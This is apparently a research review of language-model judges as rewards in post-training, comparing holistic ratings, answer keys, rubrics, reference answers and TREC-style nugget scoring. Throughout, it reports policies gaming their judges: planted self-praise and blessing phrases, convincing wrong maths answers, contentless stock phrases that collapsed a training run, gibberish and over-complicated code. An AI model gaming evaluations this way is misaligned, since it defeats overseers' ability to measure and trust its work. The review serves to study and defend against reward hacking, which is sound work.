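An answer key should reduce the bias. A judge that has to report whether a response gives the same dose as the reference is less likely to reward a confident tone. The policy hasn't seen the reference, so it can reliably get credit only by working out the dose.

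This could fail in several ways. Training might not exploit the bias, or an ordinary judge might have too little bias to matter. A judge with a key might keep its old preferences, especially if it still gives a mark out of ten. It might also malfunction, as in a training run where the judge accepted empty responses as matching the key. The policy also learns something about the key from its scores, although memorising the keys to the training questions won't help it with new ones.

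### Planting a bias and watching training find it

To test whether training finds a bias in the reward, Wang and colleagues planted one. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using one judge that scored responses against a rubric and another that checked only for a chosen feature. The reward was the rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the feature was present. They logged the two parts separately so they could see whether a rising reward came from better responses or from the bonus.

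They planted one of four features in each run: particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. Each run used one of two datasets, either VerInstruct, which contains instructions to follow, or HealthBench, which contains medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The last column of the table gives the trained model's score on a related test, IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench.

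| Dataset | Planted feature | Step at which gaming began | Test score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | none | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | none | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

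The two runs missing from the table, blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, showed no gaming. Wang and colleagues suspect these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to come across them in time.

How soon gaming began depended on how the feature related to good work. In the first 60 steps, the blessings and the particular words appeared about as often in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and gaming followed within 120 steps. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, and gaming took more than 450 steps to begin. There were only six runs, but a plausible explanation is that a feature found in good responses becomes more common as training reinforces those responses, which creates more chances for the feature itself to be rewarded. If so, length should be among the first biases a model learns to exploit, since longer answers often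 really are better.

So training does find a bias, usually within a few hundred steps, but this doesn't show how much bias an ordinary judge has. A bonus of 0.5 is large, since the team counted a rubric score above 0.5 as success, although smaller and larger bonuses gave the same ordering. The main judge also used a rubric in every run, so the experiment doesn't compare a holistic score with a key.

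The policy that had learnt self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a judge model compares each response with another model's. The policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5, even though it was almost 10 points better at following instructions.

### What policies learn from a judge without a key

Ordinary judges have enough bias of their own to mislead training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on overall scores from 0 to 9, with no reference answer. The judges were Qwen3 models trained to imitate the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which then evaluated the policies. With judges that scored without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising while the scores given by gpt-oss-120b fell. Giving these judges rubrics written by the larger model didn't solve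 the problem.

Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learnt to deceive judges instead of helping the user, as the team found when they read the responses. These judges had seemed far better because the policies also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. The same outputs did well on Arena-Hard, which uses a different judge. A stronger judge therefore can't always detect when a policy has gamed a weaker one.

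In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school maths questions and then judge its own answers without a key. Zhou then trained the model with DPO, which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely. Each pair contained one answer the model had accepted and one it had rejected. Independently of the judge, a program compared final answers with the true ones, and Zhou did not use its results in training.

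To keep the policy weak, Zhou suppressed its step-by-step reasoning. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that was correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The shares diverged because the judge accepted more of the wrong answers, 65.1% before training and 90.6% afterwards.

The possible size of this gap depends on how often the policy is wrong:

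> acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, even if the judge accepts every answer. With 20.9% accuracy, the limit was 79.1 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the policy could reason at length, it started at 83.6% accuracy, so the limit was only 16.4 points, and the gap was 8.6. A holistic judge is therefore fairly safe on questions the policy mostly gets right and riskiest on hard questions, where developers have the most to gain from training.

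Using other judges didn't help much. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 56.9% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 76.6% afterwards. A panel of judges from three model families, which all had to agree, still accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average. Using the panel's verdict as the reward made the policy better at producing wrong answers that all three judges accepted.

Length, tone and self-praise can't explain these results. The wrong answers that passed after training were tidy solutions with bad arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those that had passed before. Telling the judge to ignore length and style would not have fixed the problem, because the judge either couldn't verify the arithmetic or didn't check it.

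### What changes when the reward depends on an answer

Zhou also ran the training with an answer key, rewarding exact matches to the true answer instead of the judge's approval. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. Since the method and data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the gaming. But a program did the matching, which is possible only because the answers are numbers.

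A judge can also write its own answer key. When asked to recompute the answer with the policy's response in view, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. This fits what Zheng and colleagues found with GPT-4. Zhou then based the reward on a judge that solved the problem without seeing the response. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change stopped the policy from gaming the reward but didn't improve the policy's accuracy.

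This defence depends on the judge getting the answer right, which Qwen3-4B did on 93% of these questions when it could reason. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tried it on programming tasks that the judge often couldn't solve. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of solutions, and a loop kept the two best from each batch to start the next. The selection score gave equal weight to the pass rate on visible tests and the verdict of Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the code worked.

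One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. When the judge had no answer key, 90 of 96 solutions in one run and 93 in the other scored at least 0.8 while failing the hidden tests. The winning solution wrongly merged (1, 2) with (3, 4). The judge correctly described the line that caused this error but cited it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to commit to its own solution before grading, no solution that failed the tests scored 0.8 or higher in either run, because the judge's own solution was correct.

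On a task about parsing durations, the judge first committed to its own solution, which accepted badly formed input, and that mistake became the target. The number of solutions that scored well but failed the hidden tests rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the final solutions passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own solution, while the selection score was 0.99.

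Gozel found that this can be predicted with little compute by having the judge attempt each task a few times and running hidden tests on its solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one attempt out of three and the duration task in none. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and without a key it let through only 4 faulty solutions out of 96. The experiment covered two small tasks with two runs each, and the loop selected solutions without training a model. Still, the pattern matches Krumdick and colleagues' findings on judges that write their own keys.

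No 2026 study appears to have trained the same policy against a judge with a human-written key and a judge without one while tracking an independent measure of quality throughout. Zhou comes closest, but no language model compares responses with a human-written key in any of the training runs, and arithmetic leaves little room for partial credit or differences in wording. For open-ended questions, the evidence comes from comparing policies on benchmarks after training.

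### Three kinds of reward for medical answers

The most useful of these comparisons is in *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini scored them.

For the simplest reward, the judge rated the response from 1 to 10 with nothing to compare it against. For another, it rated how the response compared with a reference answer, on the same scale. For the remaining rewards, the judge received a rubric written for that question. Doctors wrote some of the rubrics and a model wrote the others, some with access to the reference answer and some without.

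One question in the training data is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (a unit for the amount of a dissolved substance) but recommends about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq. The other five cover the reason for a partial correction, the steps of the calculation, the patient's data, what the patient's base deficit means and the risk of overcorrection.

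A judge can check each criterion separately, and a program then computes the reward:

> reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. Suppose a response gets the formula right but recommends giving all 780 mEq at once. It could still earn credit for the formula (1.0), the patient's data (0.7) and the interpretation of the base deficit (0.3), for a reward of 2.0 ÷ 5.3, or 0.38. A yes-or-no match with the reference dose would give it 0. A rubric lets the policy learn from partly correct responses, but it can also reward a dangerous one.

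The rubric rewards in the main comparison were single ratings from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after reading the rubric. These ratings worked better overall than the formula's weighted sum. So every reward in the comparison was one overall rating, and only the information in the judge's prompt differed. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
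|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no judge | 20.4% |
| General rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Rating with model-written rubric, based on reference | 35.9% |
| Rating with human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Adding a reference answer to the judge's prompt raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2, which supports using an answer key. But rubrics written without a reference did as well as the reference itself, so much of the benefit came from telling the judge what to look for, which didn't require a hidden correct answer.

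Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, about the same as human-written rubrics. Rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no larger than the model being trained, led to 31.9%, so the rubrics didn't need a stronger model's medical knowledge. They did need to be specific to the question, since a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than tailored rubrics.

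Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the rating against a reference, but the scores in this comparison were 32.0% and 31.7%, with no margin of error given. Another of their tests appears to use the same setup as the 35.9% run but scored 37.2%, so a difference of 0.3 points is too small to show that either method is better. The lead of the rubrics based on references is more convincing, though it could also shrink in a repeat.

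The test also favours policies trained on rubrics, because HealthBench grades responses with doctors' rubrics. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learnt to exploit its biases could have scored higher on the test for the same reason. Rescoring the same responses with other judges would help to check for this, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with a panel of three stronger models. A higher HealthBench score alone doesn't show that a policy gamed its reward less.

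GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, avoids most of these problems because the grader only has to find the chosen option. On this test, policies trained with science rubrics beat those trained on general ratings by up to 7% in relative terms, which makes it less likely that the rubrics' whole advantage came from the format of the test. The gain over policies trained on ratings against a reference answer was small, which suggests that rubrics have only a modest advantage over a plain reference.

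*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of reward based on the same reference answer. For each question, the untrained version of the policy combined eight of the policy's responses into one reference. GPT-4o then judged new responses either by comparing them directly with this reference or by using a rubric based on it. Training with the rubrics gave better HealthBench scores than training with direct comparison for all three models. For two of them, it did about as well as training with doctors' rubrics, even though no person had written any part of the key. However, HealthBench also scores by rubric, and GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing.

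The argument about hidden content is weaker than it looks, because hiding a key does little good if the policy can guess what it contains. In a sample rubric from that work, for a question about mild hypertension, the criteria are to acknowledge the symptoms, suggest lifestyle changes, recommend seeing a healthcare provider, avoid a definite diagnosis and use an empathetic tone. A policy could learn a stock reply that meets nearly all of these criteria for many patients. The bicarbonate rubric is harder to satisfy that way because it requires a number.

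### Reference answers for a model that judges itself

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, compared training with and without references on general instructions. They first tested the judging alone, asking eleven models to pick the better response in each of a set of pairs that people had already compared. GPT-4o supplied the reference answers. With a basic prompt and no reference, the models matched the human choice 72.3% of the time. Adding a reference with little guidance on how to use it raised agreement to 74.0%, and adding one with detailed guidance raised it to 79.1%.

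Some of that gain came from better instructions. The team's own prompt reached 73.7% without a reference, and it helped the weakest models a lot. Llama 3 8B went from 60.1% with the basic prompt to 72.3% with the team's prompt, and to 77.5% with a reference.

For the training experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions for about $40. A Llama model and a Qwen model first learnt to imitate these answers. Each then wrote five responses to every instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, with or without access to the reference answer. DPO then made the best response more likely and the worst less likely.

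| Training | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen 2.5 7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

The reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest gain, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. Most of the improvement over imitation came from self-judging without any reference, which would be surprising if holistic scores mainly led to gaming. There may have been too little pressure for gaming to outweigh the improvement, since training lasted only one round and the policy had just learnt from good answers.

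The reference probably helped by making the judge more accurate, so the policy learnt from better choices. It can't have helped by being hidden from the policy, which had also trained on the references that the judge later used.

Both benchmarks are poor at detecting gaming. In each, a GPT-4 model compares the policy's response with one by GPT-4 and picks the better. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a constant response unrelated to the instructions won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the adjustment for length. The judge has no reason to treat GPT-4's response as correct, since it is only a competing output. The reference answers came from DeepSeek-V3, which does very well on both benchmarks, so a policy that learnt to sound more like it would probably score higher whether or not its answers were better.

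When Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama with references written by the weaker GPT-4o mini, the references added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. They take this as a sign that references help even when they aren't excellent. The two gains are so far apart that the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

For both models, references brought a substantial gain on coding and maths, where a response can be checked against a correct one. On creative tasks, the gain was still considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen. A reference poem or story is only one of many good ones, so a judge that prefers responses that resemble it may penalise a response for being different.

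## A training run in which empty responses passed the answer key

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy gamed the judge even though the answer key was hidden from it. The policy stopped answering the questions, and the judge kept accepting its responses.

### How the run collapsed

The run trained Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The smaller model wrote four responses to each of 30,000 questions. The judge received the question, the response and the reference answer, and checked whether the response's final answer matched the reference. The response earned a reward of 1 if the judge output yes and 0 if it output no. The training method was REINFORCE, which, like GRPO, makes rewarded responses more likely.

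During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The team then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. Almost every response was a stock phrase for introducing a solution, with no solution after it. A single phrase made up 94% of the responses. The judge marked about 90% of them as correct.

With a judge like that, most policies earn the most reward by not trying to answer the questions. If the judge grades real attempts accurately, a policy that answers 60% of the questions correctly earns an average reward of 0.6 by trying and 0.9 by not trying. The phrases were also easy to find by accident, since many ordinary solutions begin with one. The policy only had to stop early now and then for training to reinforce the behavior.

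It probably mattered that the same response worked on nearly every question. A wrong answer that passes on one question teaches the policy little about the next, but here each reward reinforced the same few words. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests this idea on a small model that learns single-digit multiplication. The checker accepts exactly one wrong answer per question, so its error rate stays constant. The experiment varies how many questions share the same wrong answer. According to the paper's subtitle, sharing can both suppress and amplify reward hacking, so the effect isn't as simple as this argument suggests.

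Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while a false positive that the policy can trigger at will can destroy the model. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted an error that rewarded a particular word, and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit another planted error that worked only half the time.

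### Why validation missed the fault

To see how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten responses with no content, some stock phrases and others just punctuation or a blank. They paired each one with about 18,000 questions from five test sets and asked a range of judges whether the response matched the reference answer. Because none of the responses contained an answer, every yes was a false positive.

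The researchers also checked the judges in the usual way, against human verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B answered 500 questions, five of the researchers marked its responses using the reference answers, and the team compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict. The last column of the table shows their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The team did not report kappa for Claude 4 Sonnet or o1.

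| Judge | Contentless responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one test set | Kappa with humans on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |

Qwen2.5-72B was almost as good a judge as GPT-4o by kappa, yet it accepted responses with no content more than four times as often. VerifyBench, a public test of judges that use an answer key, would not have revealed this difference either, since Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% on it and GPT-4o scored 94.2%. On a harder version of the test, their scores differed by 6 points.

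The ordinary check missed the fault because it included almost no responses that could reveal it. The model that wrote the 500 responses was told to show its reasoning and finish with an answer, so it presumably never replied with a bare introduction. Suppose a judge is right about 94% of ordinary responses but accepts 90% of contentless ones. If five of the 500 responses were contentless, it would still score about 93%. By the end of a run like this one, every response is contentless, and the same judge would be right only 10% of the time.

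A larger validation set of the same kind would have had the same gap. Deliberately empty control responses would have helped, as would fresh checks on the policy's own outputs during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend such fresh checks, with error rates measured at both the start and the end of training. Reading a handful of responses would have been enough here, although not every kind of gaming is so easy to see.

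The averages in the table also understate how often the judges would fail in training. A policy settles on whichever bad response gets the highest reward, rather than sampling evenly from all ten. GPT-4o accepted bad responses 14.6% of the time on average, but it accepted one phrase on more than half of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. General-Verifier, a small model trained specifically to compare answers with keys, averaged 9.7% but accepted one phrase on 87% of competition maths problems.

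### Hiding the question

The judges' prompt told them to compare only the final answers, and to say no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The prompt also included the question, which a judge doesn't strictly need to compare two numbers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and changed nothing else, the false positive rates fell sharply. The table gives the average over the ten contentless responses.

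| Test set | 72B judge, question shown | 72B judge, question hidden | 7B judge, question shown | 7B judge, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH (high-school maths) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject (facts and common sense) | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
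| NaturalReasoning (open questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

The exception is the 72B judge on NaturalReasoning, which still accepted half of the contentless responses. The 7B judge did fine on the same set, and the multi-subject questions also have some long reference answers, so NaturalReasoning's open questions and long reference answers don't seem to explain the result. Zhao and colleagues don't explain it.

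Hiding the question may also make a judge reject more correct answers, which these figures don't measure because they count only false positives on contentless responses. If the reference is "B" and the response gives the answer in words, the judge needs the list of options to match them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same answer if the question asks for an angle. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question for maths but warn against doing so for general questions, which the judge often needs to see. General questions are also the ones for which developers most need a language model as the judge.

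### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why the question makes such a difference. They noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes solved the problem itself and then compared the reference with its own solution instead of with the response. If the two agree, the judge passes the response, whatever it contains. The researchers suspect that large models are more prone to this.

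The effect of hiding the question fits, because a judge can't solve a problem it hasn't received. So does part of the pattern across sizes. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined low false positive rates with good agreement on ordinary responses, and the rates climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. (The smallest model, at half a billion, had the lowest rate of all, but its kappa with humans was 0.10, so it was useless as a judge.)

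Another of their experiments is a better test, although they didn't present it as one. They asked four judges to reason step by step before the verdict, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. If judges solve the problem, asking them to reason should raise the false positive rate on easy problems, where their solution will usually match the key, but not on problems they can't solve. The table gives the average false positive rates on the three maths sets, from easiest to hardest, with the question always in the prompt. The last two figures in the final column are averages calculated from the rates for the ten individual responses.

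| Judge | GSM8K: direct verdict | GSM8K: reasoning and vote | MATH: direct verdict | MATH: reasoning and vote | AIME: direct verdict | AIME: reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 95.5% | 78.7% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 87.6% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% | 96.7% | 87.7% | 82.8% | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% | 77.9% | 85.6% | 42.5% | 82.0% | 7.9% |

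When allowed to reason, all four judges accepted contentless responses most often on arithmetic, less often on high-school maths and least often on competition problems. One would expect this pattern if a judge says yes when its own answer matches the key. The most striking case is the 7B Qwen judge, which rarely accepted contentless responses to arithmetic problems without reasoning but accepted nearly nine in ten with it.

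The direct verdicts fit the hypothesis less well. LLaMA3-70B accepted 89.1% of contentless responses on competition problems, most of which it surely couldn't solve, especially when it had to answer with a single word. Claude 4 Sonnet, the model that prompted the hypothesis, had a lower rate on arithmetic (4.7%) than on competition problems (28.2%), the opposite of the expected pattern. A weaker version of the hypothesis might explain these cases. A judge that sees a question next to a correct answer may say yes because the answer is right, without noticing that it came from the key rather than the response. The judge wouldn't have to solve the problem to make this mistake, and hiding the question should prevent it just as well. Nobody seems to have tested the two explanations against each other, so both remain hypotheses.

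In either case, the judge answers a different question from the one in its prompt. This may also explain why GPT-4o rejected answers that matched Lee and colleagues' swapped keys. Here the key is right and the judge agrees with it, so the same behavior could produce false positives instead.

Telling the judge not to solve the problem isn't a reliable remedy. General-Verifier accepted one phrase on 87% of competition problems, even though its standard prompt tells it to check the student's answer without solving the question. The same prompt tells it to reason step by step, which may undo that instruction. Developers still write such prompts. *E³-Orch* (2026) reproduces the one for CompassVerifier, a newer answer-checking model. That prompt tells the model that the standard answer is always correct and that it needn't work out the answer again.

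Reasoning and voting did poorly as a general remedy. Averaged over all five test sets, they lowered the 72B judge's false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The 72B judge improved mainly on non-maths questions. Voting helps little when all five verdicts come from one model and share the same fault.

### Retraining the judge

The most effective remedy was to train the judge on examples of empty responses. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. They added 20,000 in which the response was only the opening sentence of an answer by GPT-4o mini, before any of the solution, and labelled them all wrong. None of the ten test responses was in the training data.

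A 7B Qwen judge trained on all 180,000 examples accepted 0.1% of contentless responses on average, and 2.9% in the worst case. The 32B version averaged 0.8%. The 7B judge also agreed with humans on ordinary responses (kappa 0.90), so it had not simply learnt to reject everything.

The added examples account for less of the improvement than this suggests. An earlier judge, trained from the same 7B model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, already had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The extra 20,000 examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. That reduction is still useful because training will push a policy toward the worst case.

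The verdicts in the original 160,000 examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, the same judge used in the collapsed run. Its labels were evidently good enough, probably because it was grading ordinary responses, which it does well.

Huang and colleagues trained a judge and got the opposite result. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check maths answers raised its precision on ordinary responses from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but its acceptance of responses that merely claimed to be correct also rose, from 21.7% to 35.0%. They then used the judge to train a policy, with a program accepting the obvious matches first and the judge checking the rest. The reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the policy's score from GPT-4o fell. The policy had learnt to output single symbols or long stretches of gibberish.

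Whether a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict might explain this. The judge that Huang and colleagues trained does, and so does General-Verifier. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judges give only a yes or no, as does xVerify, the most robust judge that Huang and colleagues tested. A policy trained against xVerify's 3-billion-parameter version showed no sign of gaming. Huang and colleagues suggest that a response can steer the reasoning and, through it, the verdict. Giving only a verdict isn't enough by itself, since the untrained Qwen2.5-72B also did so. Trained judges that give only a verdict have the better record, though the evidence covers only a few models.

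Zhao and colleagues tested their retrained judges only on fixed responses. They did not repeat the collapsed run with a retrained judge as the reward. That would have been the natural test, because a policy can find weaknesses that ten prepared responses don't cover.

### Later runs with other judges

Gupta and Joshi describe a later study that trained policies against a judge before and after hardening it. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on the MATH problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, and the policy was stuck within about 170 steps. The researchers then retrained the judge on contentless responses that it had wrongly accepted. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and across two datasets the retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. A new search still found responses that got past the hardened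 judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining therefore seems to remove the faults that a policy would otherwise find first, but not every fault.

The other half of those runs did not collapse, even with the original judge. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one untrained judge accepted about 24% of single-symbol responses in tests, but a policy trained against it did not game it. They suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If they are right, a judge that has been safe with one policy could fail with a stronger policy.

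*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives a reason to worry less. It trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every response. One of the seven was a language model acting as judge, and its errors were harmless. The paper's explanation is that these errors preserved the ranking, so better responses still scored higher than worse ones. In the collapsed run, however, the ranking was reversed for every question the policy couldn't answer, because an empty response scored higher than a wrong attempt.

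Complicated responses can also get past an answer key. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports training in which the agent learnt to fill its outputs with increasingly complicated code until the judge passed them by mistake. A filter for short responses, which would catch empty ones, would have missed these outputs. A separate check on the style of the output stopped the behaviour.

It is unclear how well the original rates apply to other judges. Even for the same model, they depend heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about 1% of Huang and colleagues' contentless and manipulative responses, compared with 66.8% in Zhao and colleagues' test, which used different responses and prompts. Huang and colleagues also say they improved the prompt for their trained judges by including the question, so the untrained judges may not have seen it. That would fit the effect of hiding the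 question. The 66.8% rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a developer would have to measure the rate again for any other combination of model and prompt.

All the judges in Zhao and colleagues' table date from 2024 or 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The problem is better documented for the small or older open models that developers still often use as judges. The evidence on policies is even narrower, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on maths.

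## Scoring long answers fact by fact

Unlike a maths problem, a question such as "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade" has no final answer that a judge can compare with the key, and a good response to it takes several paragraphs. Graders can instead write the key as a list of individual facts, called nuggets, and check the response for each one.

The method is much older than language-model judges and comes from TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology run by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *Proceedings* for 2003 describe a question-answering track with factoid, list and definition questions, each type scored separately. A factoid question ("Who was Abraham Lincoln married to?") has one short answer. Hildebrandt et al. (2004) explain that the goal for a definition question is to return as many relevant nuggets, or facts, about a concept as possible.

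Ellen Voorhees described the procedure in her overview of that track. An assessor listed the nuggets, which are facts that a response either contained or didn't, and marked as vital the ones that a good response must contain. The assessor then read every response and recorded which nuggets were in it. People did all of this by hand at first, but by 2005 researchers were already exploring ways to automate it. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o both to write the nuggets and to match them to responses. They tested their system, AutoNuggetizer, on TREC's 2024 track for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which programs look up documents and then write an answer.

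### From documents to a score

The track used 301 questions from Bing's search logs and a collection of 113 million passages, and it limited each answer to 400 words. AutoNuggetizer grades the answers in four steps.

1. **Collect documents.** An automatic tool rates how relevant the retrieved passages are to the question, and AutoNuggetizer keeps those that are at least related to it.
2. **Write nuggets.** GPT-4o works through the passages and updates a list of facts as it goes. Each fact has at most 12 words, and the list has at most 30 facts, the most important first.
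3. **Mark importance.** GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" (a good answer must contain it) or "okay" (worth having but not essential). AutoNuggetizer then keeps the top 20.
4. **Match.** GPT-4o receives a response with up to ten nuggets at a time and labels each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by the response.

The scores are forms of claim recall:

> All Strict = nuggets fully supported ÷ all nuggets
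>
> Vital Strict = vital nuggets fully supported ÷ all vital nuggets

"Strict" means partial support gets no credit. Vital Strict was the track's main measure, and a system's overall score is its average Vital Strict score over all questions.

Pradeep and colleagues show how GPT-4o matched five of its own nuggets to one answer to the question about African rulers. The answer says that the rulers captured people inland and sold them to European traders on the coast, that they did so for economic benefits, and that their involvement was crucial to the trade.

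| Nugget | Importance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | supported |
| African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | not supported |
| African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly supported |
| African rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | vital | supported |
| African rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | okay | partly supported |

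On these five nuggets, All Strict is 2/5 (0.40) and Vital Strict is 2/4 (0.50). If partial support earned half a point, the score over all five would be 3/5 (0.60).

A NIST assessor edited a list of nuggets for the same question and matched it to the same answer by hand. Of the five nuggets shown from that list, only one is vital, that African rulers sold slaves to European traders, and the answer supports it. The other four, about war captives, criminals, debtors and the lasting harm to Africa, are labeled "okay", and the answer supports none of them. The answer therefore scores 0.20 on All Strict and 1.00 on Vital Strict. Both sets of five come from longer lists, so none of these are official scores, but they show how much one answer's score can depend on who wrote the nuggets.

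### How well automatic nuggets rank systems

NIST's assessors graded 45 runs (a run is one system's full set of answers) on 56 questions. For 36 of these, they edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, and for the other 20 they wrote the nuggets themselves. The assessor responsible for a question's nuggets also matched them to the answers, without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

Pradeep and colleagues then compared the automatic and human rankings using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

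> τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. When GPT-4o did everything, τ against the edited nuggets with human matching was 0.887 for Vital Strict and 0.901 for All Strict. Forty-five runs make 990 pairs, so 0.887 means that the two methods disagreed about the order of roughly 56 of them. This is good enough for comparing systems.

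Agreement with the nuggets written from scratch was lower, at 0.727 for Vital Strict and 0.758 for All Strict. Some of the difference comes from having only 20 questions, since τ for the edited nuggets dropped to 0.826 on a subset of that size too. The rest may be chance, or it may arise because assessors who edit a machine's draft end up with a list that resembles it.

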